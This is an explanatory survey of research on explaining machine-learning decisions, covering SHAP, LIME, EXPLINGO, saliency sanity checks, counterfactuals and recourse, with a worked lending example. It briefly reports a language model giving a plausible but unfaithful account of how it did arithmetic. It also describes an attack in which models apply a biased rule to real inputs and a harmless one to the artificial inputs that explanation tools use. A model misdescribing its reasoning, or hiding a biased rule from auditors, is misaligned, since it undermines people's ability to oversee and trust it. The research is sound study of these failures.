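# Explaining the decisions of machine-learning models to humans: the state of research at MIT and elsewhere

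## What counts as an explanation of a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people an understandable account of why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. These systems now help to grant loans, read X-rays, steer cars and advise judges on bail, and the people affected often want a reason. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked on the problem since the 1970s, as have many groups elsewhere.

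A trained model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in features, which are individual pieces of information such as an applicant's income, and returns an output, such as a category or a price. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

An invented lender makes a convenient small case. Its model has three yes/no features, which count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. L stands for a recent late payment, U for nearly full credit cards, and S for a short credit history. The model computes

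risk score = 24L + 40(U × S)

so the 40 points count only when U and S are both 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores 30 or more. One applicant has all three features, scores 24 + 40 = 64, and receives a refusal. Since the whole model fits on one line, anyone can check a proposed account of that refusal against it.

Most models in use lack this convenience. *Explaining Explanations*, a 2018 survey from MIT by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, reports that ResNet, a popular image-classification network, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify a single picture. Its engineers could print every parameter and operation, and the printout would be a complete account of the decision, but a reader who checked one operation a second would need more than 300 years to finish it.

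Gilpin and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by its completeness and interpretability. An explanation is more complete if it describes the system more accurately, letting a reader anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. It is interpretable if a person can understand it, which requires vocabulary that is meaningful to that person. Improving one of these qualities tends to reduce the other. Gilpin and colleagues recommend offering descriptions at several levels of detail, and they consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand.

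Early expert systems largely escaped this difficulty because people had written their rules by hand. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on infections, might ask a doctor whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor could type WHY to see, in English, the rule the program was trying to apply, or HOW to see the basis for an earlier step (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, *Methods for Generating Explanations*). *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's builders, credits the influence of a 1973 essay by Gorry, who drew on an MIT group's work on kidney disease and argued that a medical program must give its reasons in terms a physician can understand. At MIT, Swartout's *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (1977) described a program that advised on a heart drug and explained its methods in English. His *Producing Explanations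 and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) pointed out that the usual technique, translating a program's code, tells the user what the program did but not why that was reasonable. Also in the 1970s, US law began to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Interest revived around 2016, once deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had produced very accurate systems with no hand-written rules to print. That year, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, presented MIT's method for training a network to extract the pieces of text that suffice for its prediction. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, also announced an explainable-AI programme in 2016, which began in May 2017 with eleven development teams (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*).

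### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes what made the model decide as it did. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing systems, after finding that many researchers blurred it. Work published in 2026 still relies on their wording.

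A simple sum shows how a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one. Anthropic traced the computation inside one version of its language model, Claude, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other determining its last digit. But when a user asks how it reached 95, Claude gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation, the school method of carrying the 1. The two-path account is faithful as far as the tracing reaches, though Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation. Most people would probably find this account harder to believe. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. Claude is not unusual in this respect. *Language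 Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, an MIT study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, found that three other language models represent numbers as a helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating it.

Plausibility also varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

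The danger is greatest when someone mistakes a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't prevent this mistake, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful just by reading it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

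An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would contain nothing about how the model reached its answers.

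Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. For instance, they delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. They also replace the model's parameters with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have been about the model, a point that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes from work by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. All such tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

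The tests are better at exposing a bad explanation than at confirming a good one, since a single counterexample shows a mismatch and no practical number of successes rules one out. An explanation shorter than the computation it describes leaves something out, so a search for failures will nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, and would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use, model and kind of input.

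### Post hoc explanations and self-explaining models

A separate method produces a post hoc explanation after the model has made its decision. EXPLINGO, for example, an MIT system described in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, takes scores that another method has assigned to each feature, such as how far a house's location moved its predicted price. A language model, separate from the model that predicted the price, then writes the scores up as a paragraph. A self-explaining model, by contrast, computes its decision from the same items it shows as its explanation.

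Rudin (2018) makes the bluntest case against post hoc methods in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A post hoc explanation is commonly a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argues that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes the original in the other 10% of cases, without indicating which ones.

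Even if an imitation matches a model's outputs, it may not explain how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has studied, so an imitation that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Using it to explain decisions would mean falsely telling black defendants that the model had rated them a higher risk because of their race. The model might still produce very different results for different racial groups, which is a separate and important question.

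The dispute is mainly about whether self-explaining models are less accurate. DARPA's planners saw an inherent tension between performance and explainability, since the best-performing methods were often the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call notional, and Rudin objects that it is not based on data. As a counterexample, she points out that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors and that US courts use for bail and parole. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as data from loan applications. She concedes that for images, deep learning has brought major gains and interpretability is much harder even to define.

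A model's design does not guarantee that its explanation is faithful, however. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input in many language models. Several researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### One decision or the whole model

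Explaining why a model refused one applicant is a different task from describing how it treats applicants in general, though explanations of single decisions can sometimes reveal the general pattern. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. After the students saw the same pictures with explanations marking the parts behind each prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

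That result is encouraging, but the test was small and its conditions were rather favorable. The students answered the same questions twice, which may have prompted second thoughts, and snow is easy to see and name. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, shows where generalizing from single cases is harder. Explanations of individual chest X-rays revealed that a model was using pacemakers as a cue for an enlarged heart, a shortcut that any doctor can understand. But *Mask of Truth* warns that such explanations may miss a cue present throughout a collection, such as the noise a particular scanner leaves in every image.

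### Who needs an explanation, and for what

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, an MIT study of the people around these systems, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to calling everyone outside the laboratory an "end user". The label covers both doctors and patients, who know and want different things. The study therefore describes what people know separately from what they need.

A loan applicant may want to contest a refusal or learn what to change before applying again. A doctor has to decide whether to accept a model's output for a particular patient, and then justify the treatment to that patient. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* concludes that doctors should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial, so that they can judge the output for themselves. Doctors have long wanted explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that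 MYCIN's builders surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program.

The driver of a partly automated car needs to predict what the car will do more than to understand what it has done, so as to know when to rely on it and when to take over. Operators in DARPA's programme similarly had to learn how an autonomous vehicle would behave on future missions. An engineer looking for faults like the reliance on snow wants to understand the whole model. So does a regulator, who must check whether a lender has obeyed the law across thousands of decisions, though a complaint may begin with just one.

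A merely plausible explanation would not be enough for any of these readers, because they all intend to act on it. In practice, engineers have benefited most. Suresh and colleagues cite earlier research in which many organisations said they wanted to give users insight into their systems, but only the organisations' own developers used the explanation tools.

Five main kinds of account are on offer:

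1. A feature attribution is a set of numbers stating how much each feature raised or lowered the model's output.
2. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have led to a different decision.
3. A rationale is a part of the input, such as a few phrases, that the model selects and then decides from.
4. A concept-based explanation describes the decision through properties that people can name, such as "close to cyclist".
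5. A self-explanation is a language model's own statement, in words, of why it gave an answer, and despite the similar name it does not make the language model a self-explaining one, because the answer need not have come from the reasons in the statement.

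## Scores for each input, and the prose written from them

The invented lender's formula is 24L + 40(U × S). The 40 points belong jointly to the nearly full credit cards and the short credit history, so any feature attribution has to split them somehow. Attributions would be easy to work out if the formula were 24L + 20U + 20S, because each term would belong to one feature.

The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, splits them by averaging. Start with a reference case, change its features to the applicant's one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each step. Then repeat this for every possible order and average the movements for each feature. The refused applicant scores 64. If the reference case is someone with none of the three features, who scores 0, the six orders give these results:

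| Order | L adds | U adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, U, S | 24 | 0 | 40 |
| L, S, U | 24 | 40 | 0 |
| U, L, S | 24 | 0 | 40 |
| U, S, L | 24 | 0 | 40 |
| S, L, U | 24 | 40 | 0 |
| S, U, L | 24 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 24 | 20 | 20 |

The late payment adds 24 points wherever it comes in the order. The full cards add 40 points if the short history is already in place and nothing otherwise, so they add 20 on average. The short history also adds 20 on average, because it adds 40 only if the full cards are already in place.

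In general, for a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A with j) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of features that leaves out j, and |A| is the number of features in A. The term v(A) is the model's output when the features in A have the applicant's values and the others have the reference case's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in A come before j. Adding U changes the output only for the sets {S} and {L, S}, by 40 points each time. Their weights are 1/6 and 1/3, so the score for U is again 20.

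SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, applies this formula to machine-learning models. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, and much of its appeal comes from their theorem that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the case's output and the reference output. A feature that has the same value in the case and the reference must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version of the theorem with an added symmetry condition. But the theorem leaves the choice of v open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

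### The choice of reference case

That choice can change the main reason for a decision. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with someone whose only feature is a short credit history, and who also scores 0. Both people have the short history, so it gets no points, while the full cards add 40 in every order.

| Reference case | L | U | S | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 24 | 20 | 20 | Late payment |
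| Short history only | 24 | 40 | 0 | Nearly full cards |

Both rows are correct, and they describe the same model and applicant. The upper row explains why the applicant scored worse than someone with a spotless credit file, and the lower row explains why they scored worse than another person new to credit. If a lender reported only the top reason, that reason would depend on a comparison the applicant never sees.

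Software usually compares a case with the average over many reference cases, often drawn from the training data. This makes the choice less visible, but someone still has to pick the data, such as all applicants or only the approved ones. Integrated Gradients, a related method, has the same difficulty. It adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the reference case to the case in question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tried it with two reference cases, one with every feature at its average and one with every feature at its minimum. The average was generally the worse choice for the questions they wanted to answer, but they saw no way to know that in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

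### How SHAP and LIME estimate the scores

Three features give only eight sets to evaluate, but 20 give more than a million, and averaging over reference cases multiplies the number of evaluations. KernelSHAP, which works on any model, therefore evaluates only a sample. Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sets of features and 100 reference cases for each explanation in their experiments. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to run much faster, but it works only on models made of them.

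LIME, the method behind the husky-and-wolf experiment, generates artificial cases near the one in question, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, usually giving the nearest cases the most weight. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. For the refused applicant, suppose the neighbourhood contains only the applicant and the three people who differ from them in one feature. The fitted coefficients are 24 for L, 40 for U and 40 for S. They add up to 104, and a constant of −40 brings the total back to 64. If the neighbourhood instead contains all eight possible applicants, weighted equally, the coefficients are 24, 20 and 20. LIME's explanation therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood, much as SHAP's depends on the reference case.

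LIME is also noisier, because each run draws new artificial cases. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studied the effect of giving a model a number such as age in bands, and found that LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME on artificial data.

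Features that rise and fall together cause problems for both methods. To leave a feature out, SHAP has to substitute other values for it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe the two usual ways to do this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The interventional version draws the values from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's known features. The observational version draws them only from people who match the applicant on those features.

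Suppose that, in the lender's example, half of all applicants have a recent late payment, and that they are the only people who live in a certain district. The model does not use the district. Counting only the term 24L, the average applicant gets 12 points and a late payer gets 24, so there is a difference of 12 to explain. Interventional SHAP gives all 12 to the late payment. Observational SHAP gives 6 to the late payment and 6 to the district, because knowing the district reveals the late payment. Interventional SHAP avoids crediting a feature the model does not use, but it has to run the model on late payers from outside the district, who do not exist in the data. It is the usual choice in practice, mainly because it is much easier to compute.

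When features are correlated, an explanation can also depend on the training run. If two features carry nearly the same information, one run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second, with little effect on accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give an example in which SHAP can rank annual income above the ratio of debt to income in about half of 20 retrainings on the same data. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when features are collinear, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay stable across retrainings and put every feature in order. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties between interchangeable features.

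Their theorem concerns a feature's overall importance to a model, and they stress that SHAP computes the correct values for each model. Averaging across models gives an auditor a more stable view of what the data support, but it is less useful to an applicant who was refused by one particular model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also found that SHAP scores can differ between types of model even when the models make the same predictions.

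### EXPLINGO: from scores to a paragraph

Few loan applicants or house buyers could interpret a list of SHAP scores, and a model with 100 features produces 100 of them. MIT's EXPLINGO system turns the list into prose. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two parts: NARRATOR, which writes the paragraph, and GRADER, which rates it. Both use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

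NARRATOR's prompt contains a general instruction, a sentence on what the model predicts, and the largest SHAP scores, each with the feature's name and value. In one example, a living area of 2,090 square feet has a score of 16,382.07 and a second floor of 983 square feet has one of 16,216.99. From these, GPT-4o wrote that the living space increases the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor adds about $16,200. Users can also supply a few paragraphs of their own, and NARRATOR imitates their style.

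GRADER gives GPT-4o the finished paragraph and the same SHAP scores. It marks accuracy as 0 or 1, completeness from 0 to 2, and fluency, meaning how closely the paragraph resembles the user's samples, from 0 to 4. Conciseness is calculated from the number of words. Zytek and colleagues rescaled the marks so that each counts for up to 4 points out of a total of 16.

To check GRADER, the researchers wrote 50 pairs of explanations and paragraphs, some with deliberate errors, and labelled them by hand. GRADER's accuracy marks matched theirs in 48 cases, and it flagged 15 of the 16 inaccurate paragraphs. But they had adjusted the prompt on those same 50 pairs, so the match is probably closer than it would be on new ones. With earlier versions of the prompt, GRADER regularly missed reversed directions, such as "raises" for "lowers", when the numbers were correct.

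The main experiment used nine sets of examples, drawn from four public datasets on house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. NARRATOR wrote up 169 explanations in 13 different settings, making 2,197 paragraphs at a total cost of $8.44, including the marking. These are GRADER's average marks in four of the settings:

| Sample paragraphs in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
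|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 machine-written | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

Without samples, the paragraphs were accurate and complete but long, and not in the style the user wanted. Adding one hand-written sample fixed the style but made the paragraphs somewhat less accurate. Adding machine-written samples as well restored most of the lost accuracy. But these samples were included because GRADER had given them full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency, so GRADER's scores were used both to select the samples and to evaluate the results.

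Some of the lost accuracy was due to errors by GRADER. The samples for one set of PDF files used phrases such as "the larger file size". GRADER had no information about other files with which to judge what counted as large, so it gave every paragraph in that set zero for accuracy in the two best settings. In one of the mushroom sets, SHAP values showed that the absence of odour and a broad gill both made "poisonous" more likely. NARRATOR reported this correctly, but GRADER marked it as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o's safety training made it overcautious about mushrooms. A simple average of the nine sets' accuracy marks in the two best settings is about 3.2, lower than the 3.8 in the overall results.

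A language model can write fluent explanations that are inaccurate. Given three sample paragraphs, Mistral-7B, a smaller model, scored 3.91 for fluency but only 0.98 for accuracy.

Zytek told MIT News that a language model checking a task often avoids the mistakes it makes when doing the task. That may be true of style and general sense, but *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which language models matched human judges on broad qualities and were weaker at verifying numbers. An accuracy check on SHAP scores consists mostly of verifying numbers.

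GRADER compares the paragraph only with the SHAP scores, so even a perfect GRADER would not check whether those scores are faithful to the model. If the lender ran EXPLINGO on the refused applicant twice, once with each reference case, one paragraph would name the late payment as the main reason and the other would name the full cards. Both would deserve full marks, as would a paragraph that accurately reported SHAP scores from a faulty calculation. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) states the assumption behind such checks, that the underlying explanation is fully faithful to the model.

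Within that limit, the prose has become more reliable. He and Martens replaced the overall accuracy mark with a narrower check. A language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the paragraph, ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the paragraph receives a list of errors to correct. They started with 100 deliberately poor paragraphs, the worst of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of paragraphs containing an error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after a second. Adding a critic that asked for smoother prose made the stated order of feature importance less accurate on four of the five datasets.

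The remaining errors tend to be believable. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, schooling and law-school admission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction of effect for 98.6% of the main features, and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini did so for 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the explanation presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. On the German Credit dataset, for instance, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, which sounds implausible, and GPT-4o mini got the direction wrong every time.

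In data on Saudi employees, these errors affected women more than men. One to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. Removing people's sex and age from the prompt did not help, because the error came from the experience figure. The two strongest language models showed no such gaps between groups.

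Van den Bulck and colleagues also found that some language models invent a reason when the prompt contains none. In a third of the student cases, the three largest SHAP scores all favoured passing. Two of the language models then presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. This is relevant to Zytek and colleagues' planned extension of EXPLINGO, which would add background reasons, for example that old houses sell for more because of their better building materials. SHAP scores don't contain such reasons, so the reader would get the language model's guess about the housing market alongside the pricing model's figures.

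### Testing the scores against the model

Whether the prose can be trusted therefore depends on the scores. The best-known test of them came from image recognition, where the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test, the randomisation test mentioned earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised a trained network's weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in a single layer while leaving the others intact, and compared each new map with the original. In a companion test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had no real relationship between images and labels to learn.

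The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, proved insensitive to the model. The maps they produce may do little more than trace the outlines in a picture. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing because people would expect a bird-recognising network to use that part of the picture.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that every method it tested that leaves the network's gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both show that object. The study created pictures with several objects, only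 one of which determined the label, and even Guided Backpropagation passed the test on them. Researchers still use the original test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. They built models that applied a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to inputs that looked artificial. Both methods compute their scores largely by running the model on artificial inputs, so the scores reflected the harmless rule. The lender above could do the same by watching for late payers from outside the district.

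Generating more realistic cases makes the attack harder, but with observational SHAP it brings back the problem of crediting features that the model never reads. The attack requires intent, and does not show that scores for an honestly built model are wrong. It matters most when the company under suspicion supplies the explanations. Günther and colleagues cite work from 2024 on building models whose explanations always look harmless, and a separate result that auditing explanations after the fact is hard.

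Even honest users find that the methods contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a study with one MIT co-author, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

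Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets to see whether they picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, had almost no correlation over individual pixels. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

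Some of this disagreement is harmless. For the refused applicant, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood ranks the full cards above the late payment, and SHAP with a spotless reference case does the opposite. Both are right, because LIME measures the effect of a small change and SHAP divides up a total. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) recommends treating every explanation as a statistic, a summary of a complicated function that needs careful interpretation. A mean and a median can likewise differ without either being wrong. The practitioners understood part of this, since 24 of the 25 interviewed said that the methods' numbers were not directly comparable, but they still expected the same top features. Agreement between methods is still useful evidence. *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME gave similar patterns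 on German Credit for the loan's length and amount, and it treats this as evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of one method, though not as proof that the pattern is correct.

### What the scores leave open

Bilodeau and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which applies even when SHAP is computed exactly. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature makes no difference, though people commonly read the scores this way.

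A second lender shows why. It uses the additive formula from the start of this section, 24L + 20U + 20S, and also refuses anyone who scores 30 or more. The applicant scores 64 with both lenders, and against a spotless reference case the SHAP scores are 24, 20 and 20 with both, so the applicant can't use them to tell the lenders apart. If the applicant pays down the credit cards, the first lender's score falls to 24, low enough for a loan, but the second lender's falls only to 44, and it still refuses.

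Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's score is the score of its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling, a flexible enough type of model, which includes most neural networks, can produce either response with exactly the same score for that feature. This is possible because the scores also depend on the model's behaviour at the reference case, which may be far from the applicant, and adjusting the model there can cancel out any difference near the applicant. No rule for inferring the model's response from the scores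 can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

A guarantee has to hold for every possible model, including contrived ones, so the methods might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three image collections. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, which makes sense, since they measure the effect of small changes directly. On images, every method was close to chance.

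*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model, then artificially strengthened each feature and measured the effect. The size of the scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28). The direction of the scores had no detectable relation to the direction of the effects.

SHAP correctly does what it was built to do, which is to divide up the difference between a case and a reference. The theorem shows that people use the result to answer a question it was not designed for. The theorem also does not apply to simple models, and Günther and colleagues work out how simple a model has to be. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the decision. By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative if the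 reader knows only that the model is some decision tree, but informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. If the second lender had disclosed that its model just adds up points for each feature, the scores 24, 20 and 20 would have given the applicant the entire formula.

Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers publish such facts about their models, or supply explanations that cover a whole region around a case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model on altered inputs. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to tell, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a fairly smooth model reacts to a small change in any of ten features. For the refused applicant, a single run would show whether paying down the credit cards would change the decision.

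## What would have changed the decision

Running a model on altered inputs can produce a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Many different changes would reverse any given refusal, so they look for the smallest one.

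In their formula, x is the person's actual data, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wants. The search looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the model's output is far from the target y′. The term d is the distance between the altered data x′ and the real data. The number λ sets the weight given to reaching the target, and the search raises λ until the output for x′ is close enough to y′.

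"Smallest" means nothing until someone decides how to compare a pound of income with a year in a job, and the choice of d settles that. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

summed over every feature k. MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median value, so a change counts as large only if it is large by the standards of the data. Adding plain differences instead of squares also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which makes it easier to put into a sentence.

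They tried this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With squared, unscaled distances, the counterfactual for one student lowered the grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. With the formula above, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4. For both black students among the five examples, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, even though the predictions came from the same network, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race didn't matter.

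### What counted most and what would have helped

For the invented lender, with its formula 24L + 40(U × S) and cutoff of 30, the search is short enough to do by hand. The scaling doesn't work for yes/no features because their median absolute deviation is usually zero, so here each changed feature counts as a distance of 1.

| Change to the applicant | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Refused |
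| No recent late payment | 40 | Refused |
| Cards paid down | 24 | Approved |
| Longer credit history | 24 | Approved |

The late payment had the highest Shapley value when the applicant was compared with a spotless one, but removing it would not change the decision. This lender refuses exactly those applicants who have both full cards and a short history, so a late payment never affects the outcome. The feature that counted most is therefore not necessarily one that would have changed the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) makes the same point against SHAP and LIME, with three case studies in which features had large weights but did not affect the decision.

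Part of the gap arises because the Shapley values explained the score, while the applicant cares about the decision. If they are recalculated with a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the late payment gets zero and the other two features get a half each. But recalculating doesn't always close the gap. With the second lender's formula, 24L + 20U + 20S, and the same cutoff, any two of the three features are enough for a refusal. Each feature therefore gets a third of the credit, yet this applicant would have to fix two of them to be approved.

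The closest counterfactual also need not be unique for either lender. For the first, paying down the cards and having a longer history are equally close, and for the other, three different pairs of changes tie. Paying down the cards is sufficient for approval but not necessary, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that nearly all existing methods supply sufficient reasons of one type. Wachter and colleagues recommend starting the search from several random points and offering the person a varied set of answers. That helps, but someone still has to decide which answers go in the letter, and the applicant can pay down a card this month but can only get a longer history by waiting.

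### Changes a person can actually make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that are within their power to alter. They look for the cheapest action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. It can rule out changing one's age, losing a degree or holding half a credit card. Because many of these limits involve whole numbers, Ustun and colleagues write the problem as an integer program, a type of optimisation for which fast software exists. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second either to find the easiest action or to prove that none exists. The proof is the main advance over an ordinary search, which may miss an action that exists. The method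 works only for linear models, which add up weighted features.

They measure cost in percentiles, so a cost of 0.20 means that even the easiest way to change the decision moves some feature by 20 percentiles. Using records of 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained logistic regressions with an increasingly strong penalty that removes features from the model. Accuracy hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. Replacing "ever" with "recently" would restore recourse.

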